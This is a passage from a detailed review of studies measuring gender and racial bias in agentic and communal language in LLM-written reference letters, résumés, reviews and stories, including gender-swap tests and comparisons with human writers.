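One of LABE's results tables lists the comparison letters under the heading "Human", and Wan and Chang include them when they conclude that people's reviews and letters show much less bias than the models'. They openly state where the letters came from. They justify using them by saying that no large public set of human letters was available, and that giving a model a paragraph about someone's life and career closely resembles how people write letters in practice.

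The resemblance makes these letters a fair stand-in for what a user might get from a chatbot after pasting in a CV, but not for letters people write themselves, because the language model still generated the words. In the paper's limitations section, Wan and Chang count only two human-written datasets, the biographies and the reviews.

The row compares letters written with context to letters written without it. The letters with context have a D of 4.64 and those without average 9.87, so the gap is about half as wide when the model has facts to work from. About 56% of sentences are agentic in both the letters with context and ChatGPT's letters without it. These results fit the idea that models rely on stereotypes when they have to make up someone's accomplishments, but they are not a controlled test of it, since the two sets of letters describe different people and came from different studies.

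Real human letters might well have a narrower gap than the models' letters. Most of the larger academic samples show little or no gender difference in agentic wording. Those studies counted words from lists, though, and their results don't convert to a D for the table.

### Real people and invented people

The men and women in the human biographies are real, so part of the gap between them may come from their careers. The people in the prompts are invented and have no career histories. A male and a female chef of the same age and race differ only in first name and stated gender, so those cues must account for any gap between them. A D of 8.5 between invented people could therefore reflect more stereotyping than a D of 10 between real people, an argument that supports Wan and Chang's conclusion better than their figures do.

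That argument shows that the models stereotype, but not that they do so more than people would, because nobody asked people to do the same task. Human writers told to write a reference for "a 40 year old Black female chef", with no other information, would also have to make things up, and they might rely on stereotypes just as heavily. The human gap could also understate people's bias. If the women in a profession had stronger records than the men, equally agentic biographies would not give the women enough credit.

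The wording of the prompts may contribute to the gap. Every prompt states the person's race and gender, and the models sometimes repeat this information. The review of Carmen credits her with a distinctive perspective "as a Hispanic female professor", and students seldom write about their lecturers that way. If the models add remarks about identity more often for women, and if the classifier labels those remarks as communal, part of the gap comes from stating gender explicitly in the prompt. Wan and Chang did not try prompts that conveyed gender through the name alone.

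A fairer test would give people and models the same facts about the same individuals. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays from supplied biographies. When the prompt gave no hint about gender roles, the essays had an agency gap of only 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to a D of 3.8.

### Results by race

Wan and Chang found no open human dataset that recorded race, so the results on race describe only the models. Texts about Black people were the least agentic in seven of the nine combinations of model and text type, and texts about Hispanic people were in the other two. Texts about White people were the most agentic in six combinations, and texts about Asian people were in three. The widest difference was in Llama 3's professor reviews, where 42.6% of sentences about White professors were agentic, compared with 32.7% for Black professors. Among the eight groups defined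 by race and gender, Black women scored lowest in five combinations and Hispanic women in four. These rankings fit Wan and Chang's conclusion that people who belong to both a gender and a racial minority fare worst, but the low scores for Black women mostly reflect low scores for Black people of both sexes. In six of the nine combinations, the difference between men and women was smaller for Black people than for any other group. In ChatGPT's biographies, for instance, D was 3.38 for Black people, 8.22 for White people and 12.96 for Hispanic people.

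### How the choice of human text changes the answer

LABE's two human datasets have very different gaps, with a D of 10.12 in the biographies and 1.86 in the reviews. A model with a D of 8.5 would look less biased than the human biographies but more than four times as biased as the human reviews. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the datasets differ in both task and writers, but a claim that a model's gap is "wider than in human writing" needs to specify which human writing.

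A study of French shows the problem more sharply because it compares the same model answers with two sets of human answers. French uses the masculine form of many nouns for mixed groups, so *étudiants* can mean male students or students in general. Linguists call the second use a masculine generic, and experiments have found that it leads readers to think of men. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) measured how often six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, used masculine generics when answering 10,000 everyday requests. The requests contained no masculine generics and referred to nobody in particular.

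One set of human answers, called oasst2, came from Open Assistant, a project in which volunteers wrote conversations for training chatbots. The other, called oracle, consisted of French Wikipedia users' replies to one another's questions. On average, the models used masculine generics in 27.57% of their answers. Every model's rate was significantly higher than the rate in oasst2, but the models' rates were similar to the rate in oracle, and in many cases a little lower. The choice of human dataset therefore determines whether the models appear more biased than people or about equally biased.

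The way of counting mattered just as much. When Doyen and Todirascu looked only at answers that mentioned people, the rate of masculine generics rose to between 69% and 76% for the models and both human datasets, with no significant differences. When they counted masculine generics as a share of all nouns for people, both human datasets (64.8% for oasst2 and 60.8% for oracle) scored higher than every model (54.2% to 58.9%). So oasst2 looked the least biased as a share of all answers and the most biased as a share of nouns for people, probably because its answers seldom mention people but use the masculine when they do. Doyen and Todirascu caution that two human datasets are too few, and the smaller one, oasst2, had only 311 suitable exchanges left after filtering.

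The same thing could be happening in LABE's professor reviews. Students write partly about exams and grading, whereas a model's review is nearly all about the professor. If half the sentences in the human reviews had nothing to do with the professor's character, and were equally common in reviews of men and women, a D of 1.86 across all sentences would correspond to 3.72 across the other half. Labelling a few hundred sentences by hand would test this.

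Surveys provide another baseline. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared eight models with a survey in four countries on which gender people associate with various jobs and household roles. When asked directly, the models gave answers roughly in line with the survey. When asked to write a script or story about someone in the same role, they shifted towards men in the local languages. This made them more male-skewed than the survey but closer to films and television made by people. The study measured the gender of the characters, not how agentic they were. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) measured competence, which is closer to agency. The words for competence in model-generated texts about men, women and other groups ranked the groups in roughly the same order as a survey of people did, though less consistently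 than the models' direct answers. However, a survey records what people believe or think others believe, and people may write more or less stereotypically than they answer.

### Stories written from the same prompts

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) makes a better-matched comparison, using fiction that people and GPT-3.5 wrote from the same prompts. It draws on about 97,000 prompts from a Reddit forum, 272,600 stories that users had written in response, and 206,226 stories that GPT-3.5 generated for the study. Software identified the most frequently mentioned character in each story as the protagonist and listed words that described the character or that a reader might infer from the plot. It then scored those words on several dimensions, such as whether they were closer in meaning to words for "powerful" or "weak". Four of the dimensions are similar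 or relevant to agency, though none matches LABE's definition of it. The table shows the average score for male protagonists minus that for female protagonists, in standard deviations across all the stories.

| Dimension | Human stories | GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Dominance (being in control) | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Arousal (being active) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Intellect | 0.04 | 0.07 |

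Male protagonists score higher than female protagonists on all four measures in both sets of stories, and the gap is always wider in GPT-3.5's stories. For power, it is about twice the gap in the human stories. This is better evidence that models widen the gap than LABE's biographies are, because the people and the model started from the same prompts and the samples are large. However, Huang and colleagues describe the biases as similar, and they did not test whether the model's gaps were significantly wider. Human writers also departed from the gender in the prompt more often than the model did, so the male and female characters in the two sets may have ended up in different kinds of story.

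The differences are tiny. Female protagonists in GPT-3.5's stories score 0.69 higher on power than those in human stories, which is more than four times the model's own gender difference. They also score well above the men in human stories. But in LABE, GPT-3.5 wrote less agentically than people did, so a model can evidently score higher than people on one measure of agency and lower on another, depending on what it is writing.

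More recent studies of workplace documents suggest that some models may have little gender gap to compare. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic and communal words in German résumés written by several families of models and found no broad difference between men's and women's. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* found no significant gender difference in length or on broad measures of language in ChatGPT's letters for orthopaedic surgery applicants, though some narrower categories differed, including words for helping others. Both studies counted words, so they could have missed some agentic sentences.

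## Tests in which only the person's gender changes

In a gender-swap test, a model receives two prompts that differ only in the cues to the person's gender. LABE's prompts work this way. A researcher might request one reference for "Daniel, who has run our warehouse for six years" and another for "Daniela, who has run our warehouse for six years". Daniel and Daniela have the same job, record and referee, so none of these can explain a difference between the letters. With enough letters for each version, random variation in wording averages out, and the remaining difference is the effect of the cue.

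The differences these tests find may not come from gender alone, because names also suggest age, class and ethnicity. If a study compares only Eric with Hannah, the letters about them may differ because Hannah sounds younger. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many names, or by keeping one neutral name and changing the pronouns. Some words also have to change with gender, such as "his" and "her" or "actor" and "actress", so a measure that counts such words can show a difference that has nothing to do with stereotypes.

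None of the swap tests below included people writing from the same prompts, so the results can show that a model treats men and women differently, but not that it does so more than human writers do.

### Letters from 2023

Wan and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. In the first, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters from prompts that gave only a name, gender, age and occupation. A paragraph about Kelly, a 22-year-old student, described her teamwork and interpersonal skills and called her a "well-liked member" of the academic community. A paragraph about Joseph, a student of the same age at the same university, called him "a natural leader".

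To check whether such differences were typical, Wan and colleagues counted words from nine lists and calculated an odds ratio for each list. This is the odds of a word from the list appearing in letters for men, divided by the odds for women, so a ratio above 1 means the words were more typical of men's letters. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.07 for leadership words, 1 for professional words and 0.91 for communal words. If agentic words made up 2% of the text in women's letters, a ratio of 1.18 would mean about 2.35% in men's, or roughly one extra word in a 300-word letter. They call the pattern significant but give no significance test for these ratios, and they describe this part of their work as preliminary.

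The second test was much larger and closer to how people use chatbots. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and swapped the names and gendered words to make a male and a female version of each. They then asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model from Stanford University, to write a letter based on each version. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca 4,228. Their 2023 classifier labelled each sentence agentic or communal, and they compared the share of agentic sentences in men's and women's letters.

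Men's letters were more agentic, with a t-statistic of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. A t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). For ChatGPT, the probability of a result this large arising by chance was about 1 in 10 septillion (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). That sounds like an enormous bias, but a t-statistic grows with the number of letters as well as with the size of the difference. To recover the size, one can convert it to Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations. With two equal groups and N letters in total:

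d = 2t / √N

The effect size is about 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca, which researchers usually class as small. If the scores followed bell curves, a random ChatGPT letter for a man would be more agentic than a random one for a woman about 58% of the time, versus 50% with no gap. In a sample of 120 letters, the same difference would produce a t-statistic of about 1.5, too low to be statistically significant.

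Labelling errors by the 2023 classifier could have made this difference look smaller or larger than it is. The results table lists t-statistics and p-values but not the size of the agency gap in percentage points.

Wan and colleagues also report that both models wrote more formal and more positive letters for men than for women. Two of those four results had p-values of 0.07, so they were significant only at the study's threshold of 0.1, not at the usual 0.05. Agency is the only measure that clearly differed by gender in both models' letters.

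The examples that Wan and colleagues chose by hand make the contrast look sharper than 58% to 42%. In one pair based on the same biography, the woman "is able to collaborate well with others" and the man is "a true original, unafraid to speak his mind". When they had software find the ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for men, the list included "respectful", "humble", "generous" and "kind", most of which would usually count as communal. The women's list included "warm" and "emotional", but the nouns most typical of women's letters included "trailblazer" and "icon". Individual words therefore fit the stereotype less neatly than the classifier's overall result does.

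### Six prompts, two directions

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the wording of the request matters. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the results. In the summer of 2023, research assistants typed prompts into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and opened a new browser session for each letter. For each of six prompts, they generated one letter for each of 100 historically male and 100 historically female American names. They also generated 100 letters for James and 100 for Mary from a single prompt, for a total of 1,400 letters.

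Three of the prompts were short and three were longer versions of the same requests. Kaplan and colleagues expected no gender difference in letters for a research post, and stereotyped differences in letters for an achievement award or a kindness award. The table shows the significant differences on their lists of agentic and communal words.

| Letter requested | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
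| Research position | No difference | No difference |
| Early career award | More for men | No difference |
| Kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| Research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference |
| Outstanding biological scientist award | More for women | More for women |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More for women | More for women |
| Early career award, James and Mary only | More for Mary | More for Mary |

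Whenever communal language differed by gender, the difference followed the stereotype. Agentic language favoured men on two prompts, women on two, and neither on the remaining two. With 100 letters per group, a difference has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant, so each of the four agentic differences was at least as large as the one in Wan and colleagues' ChatGPT letters. A test using only the short award prompts would have suggested that ChatGPT describes men as more agentic, and one using only the long award prompts would have suggested the opposite.

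Another problem, shown in the last row, is that a test with one name per gender can give a different result from a test with a hundred. On the short early career prompt, letters for the 100 women's names contained fewer agentic words than letters for the 100 men's names, but Mary's letters contained more than James's. Mary's letters also varied more in agentic language than James's.

In three of the seven comparisons, letters for women had more of both agentic and communal words than letters for men. This can happen because the method counts the two kinds of word separately. In LABE, by contrast, a letter for a woman would score as less agentic if it gained warmth, even if it kept all its praise for leadership.

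Kaplan and colleagues could not explain why the direction changed. The longer prompts ask for more specific qualities, which may draw out different associations, but how the team collected the letters could also have contributed. In each study, five assistants each collected about 40 letters per prompt. If some of them handled mostly men's names and others mostly women's, any change in ChatGPT between sessions would look like a gender difference. Batches of 25 letters for James from the same prompt differed in how much they varied on 12 measures of language, so batches may not be interchangeable.

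The most consistent result was that letters for women scored higher on "clout" for five of the six prompts. Clout is a LIWC score that rises with social words and with "we" and "you", and falls with "I". Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the result reflects a paternalistic tone towards women. However, clout is meant to measure the writer's status and confidence, so a high score does not mean that the letter presents the candidate as a leader.

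A later systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reports that Kaplan and colleagues found more agentic terms in letters for men, but leaves out the prompts on which women received more. It also reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies it examined for gender bias confirmed it. A study can count as confirming bias even when its differences run in both directions, so this figure doesn't show whether the differences consistently favored one gender.

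### Later letters for medical training

Two later tests found no difference in the language most relevant to agency. In *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT to write letters for otherwise identical men and women applying for training in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). They then used a gender-bias calculator to compare male-associated words with female-associated ones. Every letter leaned towards male-associated words. The percentage of male-biased words averaged 39.15 in letters for women and 37.85 in letters for men, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.77). The applicant's medical school, research and other activities did change the wording significantly. If male-associated words are a fair guide to agentic ones, the letters were highly agentic for both men and women, with no detectable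 gap between them.

The second test, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, used a much newer model, ChatGPT-5. In October 2025, the researchers gave it thirty pairs of prompts about applicants for orthopaedic surgery training. Each pair described a different relationship between mentor and applicant, and the two prompts in a pair differed only in whether the applicant was Eric ("he") or Hannah ("she"). The researchers switched off ChatGPT's saved memories and deleted each chat before starting the next. They then applied the same agentic and communal word lists as Kaplan and colleagues.

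| Share of all words | Letters for Eric | Letters for Hannah | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.150% | 2.110% | 0.761 |
| Communal | 0.877% | 0.855% | 0.856 |

The letters averaged just over 300 words, so both applicants received about 6.5 agentic words and 2.7 communal ones per letter. With only 30 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. Based on the p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.7 fewer to 0.9 more agentic words per letter for Eric. That rules out a difference of more than about one word, but the study could easily have missed one as small as in Wan and colleagues' letters, which would be about half a word here. Detecting that reliably would take well over 100 pairs.

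Hannah's letters did contain more personal pronouns (10.48% of words against 9.82%), more auxiliary verbs such as "can" and "has", and more words about communication. The researchers suggest that auxiliary verbs might signal hedging and that communication words might present women more in terms of their relationships. To test whether the names were responsible, they reran all the prompts with an applicant called Alex and changed only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared. However, prosocial words such as "dependable" and "loyal" now made up 3.27% of letters for women and 2.79% for men, where the first run had shown almost no difference.

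The gender differences in ChatGPT's letters look more like chance, though the researchers conclude that they are "systematic". Excluding the two lists of explicitly male and female words, the researchers tested 30 measures in each of the two runs and did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 60 tests would produce about three significant results even if gender had no effect. They found four, and none appeared in both runs. The prosocial difference had a low p-value (0.003) and is worth testing again with more letters, since words about helping others are close to communal language.

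### Résumés

Résumés leave less room for praise than letters do. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, researchers combined 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, half male and half female, and set every applicant's age at 40. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of the open model Qwen 3 each turned the 1,200 combinations into German résumés. The researchers found no consistent difference between men's and women's résumés in the use of words from German lists of agentic and communal terms.

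The résumés still differed by gender in other ways. The researchers removed the names, replaced gendered job titles with a common form, and trained a simple statistical model to predict whether each résumé was for a man or a woman. It was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o mini's résumés, 87.7% for Gemini's and 67.0% for the middle-sized Qwen model's, compared with 50% for random guessing. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist that all the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use the gendered alternative *Fachmann*, and Gemini used *Profi*, or "professional".

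This clue probably reflects German grammar more than a belief about women's abilities. *Fachmann* means "specialist man" and sounds odd for a woman, while *Fachkraft* works for anyone. The two words mean much the same, and neither makes the person sound more like a leader. One clue in Qwen's résumés was closer to agency, as the middle-sized model used *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented") more for men. These résumés would show clear gender effects in a test for any difference in wording, but almost none in a test for agentic language.

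Word lists can also miss differences in the facts a model gives about men and women. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Each prompt gave only an occupation and one of 32 names, and the model had to make up the rest. The 16 male and 16 female names were chosen to be similar in popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Compared with the men, the women were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience.

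Guilbeault and colleagues also generated 2,700 résumés with no name or gender in the prompt, a control that most swap tests lack. Compared with the people in these résumés, the women in the other résumés were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work, so the model was not simply reproducing the real workforce.

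These invented facts matter for agency even though Guilbeault and colleagues did not measure agentic wording. "Led a team for nine years" and "led a team for eight years" contain the same agentic words, but the first describes a more experienced leader. A résumé with less experience also gives a later writer, human or machine, less material for an agentic letter.

The differences are modest, however, and people make similar assumptions. The study also included an experiment on occupations and age with 459 Americans. The control group guessed that workers in an occupation were 2.15 years younger on average when they thought of it as mostly female, even after Guilbeault and colleagues adjusted for the occupation. Guessing the average age of an occupation's workers is a different task from writing one person's résumé, but the comparison gives no reason to think ChatGPT's assumption is stronger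 than people's.

Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT score the résumés out of 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women, though young women scored higher than young men. Allowing for name and occupation, each extra year added about 0.04 points, so the 1.6-year gap would change a score by less than a tenth of a point.

### Roles in stories

Tests with letters and résumés fix the person's gender and let the model choose the description. Other tests fix the roles and let the model choose who fills them. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues analysed 500,000 very short stories from five models of the 2023 generation, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. None of the prompts mentioned gender or race, and half included a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a star student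 who tutors a struggling one. They inferred each character's gender from pronouns and titles, and estimated race from the name.

This is not a gender-swap test, but it asks a closely related question. For each group, they calculated a subordination ratio:

ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

The ratio divides women's share of the subordinate characters by their share of the dominant ones, so shares of 60% and 40% would give a ratio of 1.5. Women were mostly in subordinate roles in workplace stories but mostly in dominant ones in classroom stories, even in mathematics, where the stereotype favours boys. A "men lead, women follow" rule therefore does not describe these models, and a study of only one setting would have missed the reversal.

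Race often mattered more than gender, so an average for all women would hide large differences among them. The ratio for Asian women was 3.75 in workplace stories but 0.45 in classroom stories, where the ratio for Asian men was 7.70. Characters called Maria appeared 13,580 times as the struggling student and 364 times as the star. Characters called Sarah, a name the researchers associate mainly with White women, appeared 5,939 times as the struggling student and 10,925 times as the star.

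In 14,282 stories about different-sex couples with unequal finances, the man had the dominant role in 9,483 (66.4%). Shieh and colleagues did not measure how agentic the wording was, but a character whose role is to receive help will rarely be described as making the decisions.

### Newer models or different tests

These results do not show that the agency gap faded between GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-5, because too much else changed at the same time. The orthopaedic researchers and Kaplan and colleagues used the same word lists, but the newer prompts described the applicant's work with a mentor, while Kaplan's gave only a name and a purpose. Among Kaplan's prompts, the closest match to a residency application is the letter for a research position, and GPT-3.5 showed no agentic difference there in either the short or the long version. The older model might therefore have shown no agentic gap on the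 newer test either.

The difference from Wan and colleagues' result may come from the measure or the sample size. They used a classifier that scores whole sentences, and a sample of 10,256 letters can reveal a difference far too small to detect in 60. The two résumé studies make it easier to separate the effect of the task from that of the model, because both used GPT-4o mini. The model gave women less experience when it had to invent a career, but used about the same amount of agentic language for both sexes when it worked from a detailed profile. Newer training cannot explain that contrast, though the studies also differed in language and in what they measured.

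Comparing models fairly requires giving them all the same prompts and scoring them the same way. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) did this with bedtime stories in *Once Upon a Bias*. They asked 16 models for stories of 100 to 200 words and changed only whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They repeated this for 35 countries and 12 storytellers, such as a mother, a grandfather or an aunt, and kept 62,873 stories. They counted words for agency and communion using the dictionaries by Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues.

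Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters, after adjustment for the model, country and storyteller. On a separate set of lists, words for assertiveness were 18.9% more common for sons and words for sociability were 14.4% less common. The balance between agency and communion was further towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, and the difference was statistically clear in 14. The absolute difference is small. Agency words made up 34.9 of every 1,000 words for sons and 32.1 for daughters, which is about two extra agency words in every five stories of 150 words.

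The models produced this common pattern in different ways. GPT-4.1 used almost the same amount of agency language for sons and daughters (0.9% more for sons) but 6.4% less communion language for sons. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, used 10% more agency language for sons and almost the same amount of communion language for both. The prompts and word lists were identical, so these are real differences between the models. The claims that a model favours men on agency and that it favours women on communion therefore need separate tests.

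The amount of agency language varied much more between models than between stories for sons and stories for daughters. In stories for daughters, it ranged from 16.9 words per 1,000 for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to 45.6 for Gemma 3 12B.

Bedtime stories differ from job references because the child is the audience and may not appear in the text. Muthukumarana and colleagues also counted words about every character. Their result shows that models from 2025 can still use more agency language in stories for boys, but it does not show that the same models would describe a male job applicant as more of a leader. Nor do ChatGPT-5's even-handed orthopaedic letters show that it would write even-handed stories.

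The newest model in these tests of letters and résumés is ChatGPT-5, which was tested in October 2025. Kaplan and colleagues have published their prompts and all 1,400 of their original letters, so anyone could give the same six requests to a current model, with the same 200 names and several letters for each, and measure how much has changed since GPT-3.5.

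## The same biographies written up by people, by a model, and by both together

LABE's human biographies described different people from its prompts, and none of the gender-swap tests included human writers. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, by contrast, students and a language model wrote about the same people, and the male and female versions of each biography differed only in name and pronouns. Students who worked without help had a wider agency gap than the model working alone, the opposite of what LABE's main result would suggest. But only 40 students worked without help, and the model had instructions to avoid stereotypes.

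### Four graduates and five kinds of essay

The researchers wrote four biographies of recent graduates. Each graduate had two agentic experiences, two communal ones and the same grade average. One graduate wins a programming contest with an app for stock prices, helps rural women gain confidence in English, runs the university's pitch competition and holds weekly check-ins for students during exams. The task was to write a career plan of at least 200 words, naming the most suitable career and describing the graduate's strengths, preferred way of working and likely challenges.

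The model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, run with one of two system prompts (developer instructions that come before the user's first message). The neutral prompt included the line "Do not be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs based on someone's gender." The biased prompt described men as naturally driven and women as naturally warm, asked for stereotyped job suggestions, and told the model to deny any bias. Under each prompt, the model wrote 400 essays about men and 400 about women.

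The 123 students, mostly in their final year, took the same course at an English-medium university. In a supervised lab, each wrote one essay about one graduate. Forty worked alone, 41 used the neutral model and 42 used the biased one. Those with a model had to send it at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

Wan and Chang's classifier scored all the essays. The table shows the share of agentic sentences, the agency gap in percentage points, and D, the measure used in LABE, which is twice the gap. (The published gaps come from unrounded figures.)

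| Writer | Essays about men | Essays about women | Agency gap | D | p-value of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model alone | 61.0% | 59.1% | 1.9 | 3.8 | .105 |
| Students alone | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 | 23.4 | .045 |
| Students with neutral model | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 | 6.4 | .490 |
| Students with biased model | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 | 48.4 | < .001 |
| Biased model alone | 63.1% | 28.8% | 34.3 | 68.6 | < .001 |

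### People alone and the model alone

The unaided students' gap was about six times the neutral model's, and more than twice the gap in LABE's human biographies. Differences between real careers cannot explain the students' gap, because the men and women had identical records. Classifier error is also unlikely to explain it, since it would probably shrink the students' gap more than the model's.

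The students also used more agentic language overall. Their essays about women were slightly more agentic than the neutral model's essays about men, much as in LABE's biographies. So an unaided student would have written a more agentic essay about a woman than the model would, even though the students treated men and women less equally.

The size of the students' gap is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 22.7 points. The researchers advise caution because a sample this small can reliably detect only much larger gaps. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size.

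They also did not test whether the unaided students' gap was wider than the model's. It was 9.8 points wider, and the published standard deviations give a rough standard error of 5.7 and a 95% range of about −2 to 22. The two gaps could therefore be equal. But the model's gap is unlikely to be more than about 2 points wider than the students', which suggests that this model, with this prompt, did not stereotype much more than these students did.

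The prompt is a bigger limitation than the sample size. The researchers told the model to ignore gender, which people asking a chatbot for a reference don't usually do, and they didn't run it without that instruction. They also didn't tell the unaided students to avoid stereotypes. The comparison therefore can't show how the model would have written without a warning, or how the students would have written with one. In LABE, the letters that models wrote from supplied biographies had a D of 4.64, close to the neutral model's 3.8. This suggests that having facts to work from may matter more than the warning, but those letters came from other models and described other people.

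The students may also differ from the people who usually write references. About 72% of them were men, and they were writing about strangers. A manager who has worked with someone for years knows more about them than a five-line biography would show, and might rely less on stereotypes.

### Whether neutral help narrowed the gap

Students with the neutral model had a gap of 3.2 points, against 11.7 for those without help. The researchers conclude that a carefully configured assistant may reduce stereotyping, but they did not test this difference directly either. Their main test was for any difference in the gap among the three groups of students. They found one (p = .014), but the group with the biased model could account for it. On the published figures, the difference between unaided students and those with the neutral model is 8.5 points with a standard error of 7.3, so it could easily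 be due to chance.

Most of the narrowing came from the essays about men, which had an agency level 7.4 points lower with the neutral model. The level for essays about women was only 1.2 points higher. If the effect is real, help from a neutral model would make the essays more equal without making women sound much more like leaders.

Part of the neutral model's apparent benefit may come from differences in who was writing. Judging by a breakdown of the results for male students, women made up about 41% of the neutral group but only 15% of the unaided group. (The shares are approximate because the men in the breakdown add up to 91, but the study had 89.) Among male writers, the gap was 12.7 points without help and 8.3 with the neutral model, a difference of 4.4 points, compared with 8.5 among all writers.

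### What the biased prompt changed

The biased prompt mainly affected the essays about women. In the model's own essays, it lowered women's agency level from 59.1% to 28.8%, while men's did not change significantly (61.0% to 63.1%). In the students' essays, women's agency level was significantly lower with the biased model than with the neutral model or no model, while men's did not differ significantly between the groups.

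The researchers describe this as suppression of women's agency. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether achievements were left out or warmth was added, but in one example from the paper, a student's essay about a woman left out the agentic experiences in her biography.

Much of the model's slant carried over into the students' final text. Switching from the neutral to the biased prompt widened the gap by 32.4 points in the model's essays and by 21.0 points in the students', about two-thirds as much. The difference between the two groups of students who used a model is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the biased-prompt group's gap was larger than the unaided students' gap is weaker. The researchers call that difference significant, but they report no direct test of it, and a rough one gives a p-value of about .09.

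They also suggest that some students resisted the bias more than others, because scores for women varied widely in the biased group. This is weak evidence, because scores for women varied slightly more among students who had no model.

No student using either model reported anything unusual about its suggestions, although the question was optional. They did know that the model had influenced their writing. On a five-point scale, the biased group rated that influence 3.90 on average, close to "quite a bit", and the neutral group rated it 4.07. The students apparently missed the slant, which would have been hard to see because each wrote about only one graduate, and a manager drafting a single reference has the same problem.

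### Which careers they recommended

The researchers also checked whether the recommended career matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender. A career counted as a match if more than 60% of American workers in it shared the graduate's gender.

| Writer | Careers matching the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Neutral model alone | 35.1% |
| Students alone | 45.0% |
| Students with neutral model | 39.0% |
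| Students with biased model | 71.4% |
| Biased model alone | 74.0% |

The biased group matched the stereotype significantly more often than either other student group. The unaided and neutral groups differed by two essays (18 matches against 16), and their order reverses if the cut-off is 55% instead of 60%.

The match rate is a poor measure of stereotyping on its own. A writer who recommended engineering to everyone would match the stereotype for every man and no woman, and would score about 50% despite treating men and women identically. The neutral model came close to this, recommending male-dominated careers to 270 of the 400 men and 270 of the 400 women. Under the biased prompt, the share of women who got female-dominated careers rose from 2.8% to 93.5%, while the share of men who got male-dominated careers fell from 67.5% to 54.5%.

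Some of the labels are also odd. The study, which did not take place in the United States, matched "politician" to the same category as managers of social services, and so counted it as a female-dominated job.

The choice of career probably affected the agency scores too. A plan to become a teacher will contain more sentences about helping people than a plan to start a company. Part of the agency gap may therefore reflect the job the writer chose rather than how the writer described the graduate. Comparing only essays that recommended the same career would help separate the two, though with 123 essays there would be few to compare.

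### Why other experiments found less transfer

An earlier experiment found no transfer of bias from model to writer. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, asked 231 students to write reviews of a business plan in German. One group had no help, one had advice from an older kind of software, and three had sentence suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The main measure compared how often each word appeared near words for men and near words for women:

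bias(word) = log [P(word near male words) / P(word near female words)]

A score of zero means that a word is equally common near both. Average scores were close to zero in every group, and the groups with language models did not differ significantly from the group without help.

The models' suggestions, however, showed no measurable bias either, so the students had none to pick up. The business plan was for ski lessons, and the suggestions probably contained few mentions of men or women. Wambsganss and colleagues acknowledge that the task was poorly suited to measuring gender bias. Their result is reassuring about that kind of assignment, but not about reference letters, which always describe a particular person. *Contaminated Collaboration* avoided this problem by confirming that its biased model was biased before giving it to students.

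*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) used deliberately slanted suggestions, but only one word at a time. Its 414 participants wrote short stories on a phone. Most saw up to three suggested next words, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and 74 saw none. For some stories the suggestions followed a stereotype, such as "he" for a president, and for others they went against it. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

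| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.67 | 34.33 | 2.38 |
| Detective | 6.44 | 10.29 | 1.37 |
| Doctor | 6.33 | 7.56 | 1.23 |

Counter-stereotypical suggestions reduced the imbalance but never reversed it, partly because people rejected suggestions of female characters more often. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if 26.3% of suggested detectives were women, roughly their share of real American detectives, women would make up only 17.7% of the detectives in the finished stories. For women to make up 26.3% of the detectives in the stories, the software would have to suggest them 52.2% of the time.

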